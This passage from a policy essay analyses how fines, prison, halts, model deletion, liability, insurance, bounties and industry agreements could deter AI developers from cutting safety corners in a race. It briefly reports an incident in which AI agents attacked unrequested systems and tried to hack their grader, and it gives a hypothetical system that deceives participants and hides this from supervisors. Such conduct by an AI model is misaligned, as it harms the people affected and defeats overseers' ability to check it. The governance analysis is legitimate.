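The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make individuals as well as companies liable. According to Reason, no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, even for internal use, so the law might reach investors as well as engineers. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, people who violate the bill's pauses and prohibitions or try to get round them would face up to 20 years in prison. The office compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.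 Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

A winner would lose more from dissolution or confiscation of the prize as the prize grew, but dissolution would hardly deter a company that expected to go bankrupt anyway. The threat of prison would still matter to that company's executives, who would have most of their lives ahead of them after the bankruptcy.

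The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and Fortune considers it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Casar has called a narrower bill against "recursive self-improvement" a priority for the next Congress. The term refers to AI repeatedly designing better AI. He thinks the narrower bill might attract Republican support.

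Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the bill would make existing AI illegal. Its ban covers any system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which the bill defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models could already do both.

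The sponsors intend to halt frontier development, at least for a time, so they may accept some of this breadth. But that breadth could make the law a weaker deterrent against the worst conduct. If an engineer's ordinary work already carried a possible 20-year sentence, moving to a much more dangerous project would add little legal risk. Prosecutors would also have to choose among thousands of potential defendants, and an engineer might reasonably expect them to choose someone else.

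### Other bills that reach individuals

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fine developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would go further by making wilful violation of an emergency order a crime. Under general federal law, anyone who knowingly helps commit a federal crime can face the same punishment as the person who commits it, so executives and staff who kept working on a suspended model could be at risk of prosecution. An executive who skipped a safety test before the government issued any order would not face that charge. The main provisions of the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act target companies.

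S. 321, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would prohibit the export of AI technology to China. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban, conspired to break it or helped someone else to do so would face the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act. Individuals could be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison.

The other bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 2938, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme. A person who deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. A founder with $50 billion could pay that minimum for more than 130 years, while most employees could not pay it for a week.

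### How shareholders can cancel a fine on a manager

Even a fine large enough to frighten a manager may fail if the company changes the manager's pay. Admati and colleagues modelled this problem. In their model, a government sets fines, which can fall on a company or its manager. The company then designs a pay contract that maximises its profit after fines, and the manager divides the company's limited capacity between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it.

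The model assumes that enforcement is initially weak enough for misconduct to be profitable. If the manager's pay contract stayed the same, a significantly higher fine would generally reduce the harm. But shareholders who profit from the misconduct can give the manager a larger equity stake. This raises the manager's share of the gain and can offset some or all of the fine's effect. Shareholders can also promise to reimburse the manager or pay for insurance.

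The executive with 1% of the company would gain $500 million from the violation, so an expected personal fine of $1 billion would deter them. But shareholders could make the violation worthwhile again by raising the executive's stake to just over 2%. In a company worth $500 billion, the extra 1% would cost the other shareholders a little over $5 billion, leaving them most of the $50 billion gain. With a $30 trillion prize, the executive's original 1% would already bring an average gain of $15 billion, so shareholders would not need to change anything.

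The equity stake an executive needs to offset a personal fine is the expected fine divided by the company's gain, so it shrinks as the prize grows. A board may create this offset unintentionally by offering more equity to keep a valuable executive. Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, cited by Admati and colleagues, found that chief executives with profitable stock options were more likely to misreport earnings.

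Crocker and Slemrod, whose work on corporate tax evasion Admati and colleagues discuss, found that fines on managers are still generally more effective than fines on companies, even though changes in pay could undo part of the effect. The law can also limit some forms of compensation for fines. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, does not let a company reimburse a criminal fine if the executive had reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. However, neither rule prevents a board from granting more shares in advance.

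### Paying people to risk prison

The model of Admati and colleagues covers only monetary penalties. Insurance may pay for an executive's lawyers, but nobody else can serve the executive's prison sentence. A company can still pay people in advance for risking prison, as employers do for dangerous work.

Someone who would accept a guaranteed prison term only for $200 million might accept a 25% risk of it for about $50 million. A cautious person would ask for more. Paying twenty such people would cost the company $1 billion, or 2% of what it expects to gain from the violation. On these figures, a company could pay people to risk prison almost as easily as it could pay a fine.

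Paying staff to take part in a violation would be much harder to arrange in practice than in theory. A written offer would be evidence of a conspiracy, and a court would not enforce the promise if the company failed to pay. Anyone who turned the offer down could become a witness, and some people would refuse any amount the company was likely to offer. Ordinary equity avoids most of these problems because it rewards staff if the company wins, so nobody has to mention the violation. But it gives the most to founders and executives and very little to an employee who owns 0.001% of the company.

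### Evidence from banks and listed companies

The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for the financial crisis. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in an area it covers. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Those firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

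The penalties have been small compared with the stakes of an AI race. Regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 over a failed computer migration for which they had fined the bank £48.65 million. A related law allows up to seven years in prison for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but no one had been convicted under it by 2025.

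The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States adopted in 2002 after Enron collapsed, carries a heavier penalty. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements can receive up to 20 years in prison. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) compared American companies' accounts from 1987 to 2005. Earnings manipulation through accounting estimates rose until the Act passed and then fell, while manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target, increased after it passed.

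That pattern suggests executives switched from methods that might send them to prison to ones that were harder to prosecute. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat of prison from the effects of the rest of the Act or the shock of the scandals that led to it. AI developers might make a similar shift, for example by running every required test but choosing easier versions.

In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when changes in marital property law protected part of newly married bankers' family wealth from creditors. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. Personal exposure made bankers more careful, but they were risking only money, and only for ordinary banking profits.

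### Finding the responsible person and proving intent

Admati and colleagues argue that enforcement against companies fails partly because responsibility is diffuse. Many people contribute to the release of an AI model, and each may have relied on someone else's judgement that it was safe. The British regime addresses this by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. A law on frontier AI could likewise require a named executive to certify that the developer had completed its safety tests.

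An executive's signature on a false certification does not prove that the executive knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in connection with its $2.7 billion accounting fraud. AI safety leaves even more room for honest disagreement than accounting, because experts often differ about what a test result means.

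Some laws avoid the problem by not requiring proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for rodent contamination in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent it. He was fined $250. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. Courts are much less likely to accept 20-year sentences on that basis.

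The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act extends criminal penalties to reckless violations. Prosecutors would have to show that a defendant ignored a serious risk, which is easier than proving a deliberate breach. A developer's own risk assessments could provide evidence of this. Executives might then avoid commissioning assessments that could be used to convict them, so the law would also have to require testing.

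### Beliefs, borders and pardons

The table of shares understates what some people would gain because it includes only money. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, the company he led. A founder may want power or a place in history. Others may believe that a less careful rival will cause a catastrophe unless their own company wins. For someone who thinks that millions of lives depend on the result, W could outweigh any prison sentence, even if they own no shares. Beliefs about danger can also help the law, since an employee who thinks the project itself is dangerous may refuse large rewards.

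A founder could also move the work abroad. Countries generally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, so an American ban would be hard to enforce against staff in a country without one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, lawmakers in the United Kingdom have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar laws. Even without such laws abroad, many researchers would hesitate to take a job that might prevent them from returning home.

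Prison deters the staff of a winning company only if the state can still imprison them after the company wins. If it can, and a violation carries a 25% chance of conviction and raises the company's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, a person would break the rule if they valued victory at more than five times the loss from prison. If only losers go to prison, the chance of prison falls to about 14%, and the person would break the rule if they valued victory at more than 2.75 times that loss. For staff of a front-runner whose chance of winning would rise from 85% to 90%, the chance of prison is only 2.5%, and they would break the rule if they valued victory at more than half the loss.

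Even without a decisive strategic advantage, a company that won the race might be able to protect its executives and staff through pardons. The president can pardon federal crimes, and might be willing to if the government depended on the company's technology. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to violating anti-money-laundering law, and his company agreed to pay more than $4 billion. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. A presidential pardon does not cover crimes under state law, so executives charged with a state offence would have to persuade a state government as well.

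## Stopping the violation or shrinking the prize

Fines and prison terms punish a violation after it happens. Governments could also act sooner by stopping a violation before the developer benefits from it, charging developers for dangerous conduct during the race, or making the winner share so much of the prize that finishing first is worth less.

Economists have long studied when a state should prevent an act instead of punishing it. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) classified enforcement methods by the type of sanction, who takes action and when. A state can refuse permission to run a nuclear plant, fine a hotel for having no sprinklers even if there is no fire, or wait for harm and make the responsible party pay. In a later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell concluded that prevention is attractive when sanctions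 are too weak to deter, either because offenders are hard to catch or because they have too little to lose. He suggested an injunction for a firm that could cause great harm but owns few assets.

A penalty for an act can also be smaller than a penalty for the harm it causes. In Shavell's example, an act brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if harm occurs must reach 500 to cancel the benefit, while a certain penalty for the act need only reach 50. Fining developers for skipped tests is therefore easier than making them pay for disasters. But with a $30 trillion prize, even a certain fine for the 5-point violation in the earlier examples would have to be $1.5 trillion, three times the value of a $500 billion developer. On Shavell's reasoning, the state should prevent the violation because the developer couldn't pay a large enough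 fine.

To stop a violation before it happens, the state has to know in advance which acts are dangerous. Shavell thought later intervention worked better when companies knew more than the state, because actual harm is evidence of danger. AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. The cost of supervision is less of an obstacle, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas Shavell's example of putting a police officer in every car would be far too expensive.

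### Penalties that cost time

A developer that skips a required test gains time, and a regulator can take that time back. Suppose a developer would finish in month 24 if it ran a three-month test and in month 21 if it skipped the test. Its closest rival would finish in month 23. If the regulator discovers the violation, it orders a three-month halt to training.

| When the regulator discovers the violation | When the developer finishes | Who wins |
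|---|---|---|
| Never | Month 21 | The developer |
| Month 10 | Month 24 | The rival |
| Month 20 | Month 24 | The rival |
| Month 22 | Month 21 | The developer |

A halt that begins before month 21 puts the developer back behind its rival whether the prize, V, is $1 trillion or $30 trillion. The penalty is a lower chance of winning, so V cancels out of the condition for breaking a rule, as it did when a scandal reduced a developer's lead. If the regulator discovers the violation in month 22, the race is already over and a halt can't change the result.

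A three-month halt offsets a three-month gain only if the violation is certain to be discovered in time. If the chance of timely discovery were 25%, the halt would have to last about a year, assuming each month of delay sets the developer back equally. The heaviest penalty of this kind is exclusion from the race, for example through the loss of a licence. If a violation would raise a developer's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, exclusion would take away the whole 45%, so it would deter the developer if the chance of timely discovery were above about 11%. For a front-runner moving from 85% to 90%, a 6% chance of timely discovery would be enough. For a company moving from 1% to 2%, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

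Exclusion therefore works best on the leaders, who are the hardest to deter with fines if a winner can refuse to pay. It does much less to deter a company that expects to lose.

A halt to training may delay a developer by less than the length of the halt, because researchers can still improve their methods and prepare the next training run. A ban on internal use would cause a longer delay if the developer relied on its own models for research. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could impose both, and 90 days would be about long enough for the example above. But they apply only to imminent catastrophic risks, so a developer that skipped a test would lose no time if its model turned out to be safe.

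Orders also need enforcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. At that maximum, ninety days of defiance would cost $1.8 billion. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the expected gain from defiance would exceed the fine as long as it raised the company's chance of winning by more than 0.18 percentage points.

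A regulator that can physically stop the work need not rely on fines. Shavell gives the example of an authority locking the doors of a power plant, and the equivalent for AI is cutting off computing power. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that several frontier developers work closely with a few cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft. These providers have large businesses outside the race, so the threat of a fine is more likely to make them obey an order to cut off a developer. A provider may still resist if it has invested in the developer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Google runs its own data centres, so the state would have to shut those down directly.

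### Deleting a model built in breach of the law

A regulator can also demand that a company destroy what it gained. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, introduced this remedy in 2019. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had collected from consumers and any algorithms derived even partly from it. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter reasoned that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms developed with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

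A developer ordered to delete a model loses more when the model is worth more, so the penalty scales with the prize better than a fixed fine does. The developer also loses the time it needs to train a replacement. But its staff would remember how they built the first model, so the second attempt would probably be faster. If the deleted model had already helped to design a successor, the order would have to cover the successor too.

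Judges may be reluctant to go that far. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee describes how regulators and litigants have extended the remedy from models built on unlawful data to models whose use causes harm, and concludes that the remedy is often inappropriate. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI. If a developer skipped a safety test, a judge could instead order it to withdraw the model and run the test, which would take back roughly the time the developer had saved.

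### Damages for near misses

A court cannot collect full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. The law professor Gabriel Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines a system meant to recruit people for a drug trial. It deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

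Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the jury also found that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would then award each participant a further $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay for the risk before anyone had won the race, while it still had the money. This raises both the penalty and the chance of collecting it in the condition for breaking a rule.

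Weil's award covers the whole risk only if every such release leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion. Even that might not deter a developer that expected to gain $50 billion from releasing the system early, because the award depends on the risk to the public, not the prize. The essay *Foom Liability* suggests a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, for an AI that seriously tried to take over the world but caused no clear harm to innocent people. Its author worries that much larger penalties would leave only the wealthiest organisations able to work on such systems.

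American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are wary of awards many times larger than the actual harm. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He also thinks a jury could judge the risk better than a regulator could beforehand, because the jury would have seen how the system failed.

Chen's economic model of liability for AI products partly supports Weil. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society, even when it discourages research. But liability cannot produce a fully efficient result when companies can direct research at reducing extreme risks, and rules that limit those risks may work better.

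Weil acknowledges that his plan would fail if catastrophes came without smaller warnings. The plan also does not address the pressure developers put on one another. If a company published a model that helped its competitors catch up, and one of them cut corners and caused a disaster, no court would plausibly hold the first company responsible.

Some near misses would not even lead to a claim under current proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers liable without proof of fault, but only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

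Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that developers that expect lawsuits have a reason not to look for dangers, since their own test results could help a plaintiff prove that they caused the harm or knew about the risk. Weil prefers liability partly because regulators know too little to write good rules, but if Ramakrishnan is right, liability could keep them ignorant. A large pending claim might also lead a developer to race faster, hoping to earn enough to survive it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts or officials checking the work before any harm occurs. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate, but he doubts that this would be enough.

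### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and the required coverage would rise as models became more dangerous. A developer could not release a system unless it could get affordable insurance for it or raise enough capital to cover itself. The premium is due before any developer wins the race, so the insurer does not have to collect it from a company that has become too powerful to sue.

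The price of the insurance would be a weak deterrent in a race. Suppose the law required $100 billion of cover, and the insurer thought that skipping a test would raise the chance of a full claim from 1% to 2%. The premium would rise by about $1 billion, a fiftieth of what the violation was worth in the earlier example. An insurer would have much more influence if it refused cover, because it could delay the release. Insurance would then work like a licence, with a private company deciding who gets one.

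Insurers do not always make their customers more careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs the care insurers can demand against moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, lists ways insurers can reduce risk, such as monitoring customers, setting safety conditions and funding research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to treat safety as a formality.

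Trout expects a broad insurance requirement to work less well than a narrow one covering only catastrophic risks. He would encourage the major developers to form a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own together. He would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. Such an insurer would have little reason to stop its owner from racing.

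Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear operators to carry insurance up to a limit and capped their liability there, because AI developers could then ignore the largest losses. But insurers can run out of money too, and none could pay $16 trillion after a pandemic. An insurance requirement that begins when a model is released would also not cover a developer that won the race by using its best models only internally.

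### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's shared residual liability, which would make other frontier developers pay what the responsible company could not, might also help to catch violations.

Suppose a violation adds one percentage point to the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $500 billion. The other developers would owe the remaining $1.5 trillion. A rival responsible for a fifth of that would owe $300 billion, so the violation would add $3 billion to its expected costs. That would justify a serious effort to find out what the developer was doing. If the rival reported the violation in time for it to be halted, the scheme would help raise p, the chance of detection.

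Competitors may already want to report one another if the penalty is a halt. If halting one developer raised a rival's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by 5 percentage points, the halt would be worth $50 billion to the rival, far more than the $3 billion it saves in shared liability. This incentive could lead to false accusations as well as true ones, and developers that were all breaking the same rule might prefer to keep quiet.

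Friedman took the idea from the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. He expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and suggests exempting these agreements from competition law. Developers might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer more cover to members with better safety practices.

A developer might take more risks if it expected its rivals to share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer pay everything it can before its rivals owe anything. If the law spared the developer from bankruptcy, its rivals' payments could be loans that it had to repay. He also sees an advantage in the remaining temptation to take risks, since rivals that expected recklessness would watch more closely.

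### Paying people to report violations

*Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes a more direct way to raise the chance of detection. Everyone would have to carry insurance against legal penalties, and courts would punish almost all crimes with fines, giving offenders and their insurers a reason to prevent crimes. Anyone who proved a violation would receive a bounty, which would give investigators a reason to look for them. Hanson's follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, sets the fine at the harm to society divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement.

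*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies this to AI development. Each additional colleague could claim the bounty, so a large project would be hard to hide. Insurers could also charge more to people who behaved suspiciously, such as by buying many of the chips used to train AI. The post calls the idea a "hare-brained scheme", but the point about colleagues fits a frontier developer well. In the earlier example of a violation that needed twenty people, a bounty that raised each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 15% would raise the chance of at least one report from 64% to 96%.

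The bounty would have to be large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in major cases. An employee who received 30% of the maximum fine under SB 53 would get $300,000, less than the $500,000 the employee in the earlier example expected to gain from the violation. The state could pay more than the fine, but Hanson warns that a large difference between the two can encourage people to create crimes. An employee might cause a breach to collect the bounty for reporting it.

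Hanson also suggests a bounty that rises with the time since the crime, so that investigators earn more for harder cases. In an AI race, this would reward a witness for waiting to report until a halt was useless, so the bounty should fall over time instead.

Bounties would be more useful alongside a halt than alongside a fine, because an early report lets the regulator act before the developer wins.

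### Sharing the prize in advance

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. The promise costs them little today because such profits are unlikely for any one company, but it reduces V, the difference in payoff between winning and losing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier model of an AI race. Each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, and the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every developer with nothing.

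A developer's "enmity", e, measures how bad it considers a rival's victory. At 0 it does not mind losing, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its closest rival's by g. To overtake a leader with safety level x, the rival has to accept a safety level just below x − g, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × x. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

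x ≤ g / e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that this allows, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The clause makes losing less painful, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the loser may also value. If the winner gives away a share t, and d measures how much developers dislike the donations on the same scale as enmity, the effective enmity becomes

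e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d).

With d at 0.25, pledging half the prize lowers enmity from 0.5 to about 0.29 and the chance of disaster from 60% to 30%. Pledging two-thirds removes the risk and raises the leader's expected value of winning from 0.4 to about 0.83, because the leader is then certain to avoid the disaster.

Bova and colleagues found that developers often had good reason to join the clause. In a typical two-developer race, they were better off pledging the whole prize if d was no higher than about 0.4. Joining became more attractive as the race became more dangerous, for example when there were more competitors or they were more closely matched in capabilities.

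These results depend on developers fearing the disaster. A founder who thinks a disaster is very unlikely has less reason to trade profit for safety. The clause would still reduce the gain from a violation, but perhaps not enough for a fine to work. If developers pledged two-thirds of a $30 trillion prize, a violation that added 5 points to the chance of winning would be worth $500 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter it would be $2 trillion. A pledge of 99% would reduce that fine to $60 billion. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away, which is difficult if the founder wants control over the technology.

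### Whether the winner would keep its promise

Bova and colleagues call the windfall clause highly credible because developers in their model rarely want to abandon it when they learn who is ahead. The leader would like to weaken a strong clause but still prefers it to none, since the race would be more dangerous without it. Once the leader has won safely, it no longer has that reason to keep the clause. The model has no later stage in which the winner decides whether to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause therefore reduces V only for developers that expect someone to enforce it.

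OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer may revise such a promise long before then. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any profit above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. An October 2025 restructuring removed the cap and left the nonprofit with a stake of about a quarter. Developers could make a promise harder to revise by giving shares to an independent fund at the start, though the fund could enforce its rights only if the winner still obeyed the courts.

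The clause also has to cover every developer in the race. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no developer gives up part of the prize while a rival keeps all of it. A single developer could then block the clause by refusing to sign, perhaps with the support of a government that wanted it to win.

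## Binding the rivals by agreement

The windfall clause is an agreement about the prize. Rival developers could instead agree on their conduct, for example by running the same tests or limiting how fast they improve their models. A government can impose such limits on companies in its own territory, but states can bind one another only by treaty or by threats.

### How much of the temptation comes from rivals

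A developer may break a safety rule because it wants the decisive advantage, or because it fears what will happen if a less careful rival wins the race. An agreement that also binds its rivals can remove much of that fear.

Suppose a developer values beating a careful rival at $200 billion and beating a reckless one at $1 trillion, because it expects a reckless winner to cause a disaster. A violation that raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points is then worth $50 billion if the rival is reckless, but $10 billion if an agreement makes the rival careful. At a 25% chance of detection, the agreement lowers the fine needed to deter the violation from $200 billion to $40 billion.

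*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead adds that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

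An agreement does much less to restrain a developer that simply wants the prize. If two equal developers both run a required test, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one skips it, its chance rises to 55% and the other's falls to 45%. If the other then skips it too, both return to 50%. Skipping adds 5 percentage points whatever the rival does, so with a $1 trillion prize the necessary fine stays at $200 billion. This developer might sign an agreement and then break it. The agreement would restrain it only if it also brought better detection or a heavier penalty.

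### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

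The signatories wanted the means to slow down later if necessary, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause. Signing therefore required very little sacrifice from their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI's builders that the technology may soon need a slowdown, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

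Amodei published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

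His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trains them.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
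- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft responded favourably within hours, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed and Washington called the idea a hoax.

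On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the outline's five principles. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry, which Parekh explains as capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

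Amodei would let states pass stronger laws and would leave existing liability in place, so a developer that obeyed the new rules could still face lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

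The speed limit gives a rough measure of how much rivals matter. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the company is willing to wait four to six times as long if its competitors must too. It also postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei noted that six weeks is a long time when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. These are one company's choices, and he calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

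### Monitors without penalties

Karpf's main objection to the September plan was that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. He doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's backers paid them as well as its own engineers, he argued, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check, but if they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has over it.

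The November proposals answer part of this objection. Amodei now argued that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His proposed law would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model, which would delay the developer as well as cost it money. But until Congress passes a similar law, an evaluator who finds a broken promise can only report it.

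The White House has moved in the same direction without new legislation. Its Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, though these commitments are voluntary.

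An older problem with promises between companies is that nobody has to decide whether the conditions for keeping them have been met. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI itself would judge whether a project met those conditions.

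### Antitrust law

American law may forbid the agreement that would solve this problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

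Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to join in. A formal contract to pause carries the most legal risk. He thinks companies could more easily defend separate contracts with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

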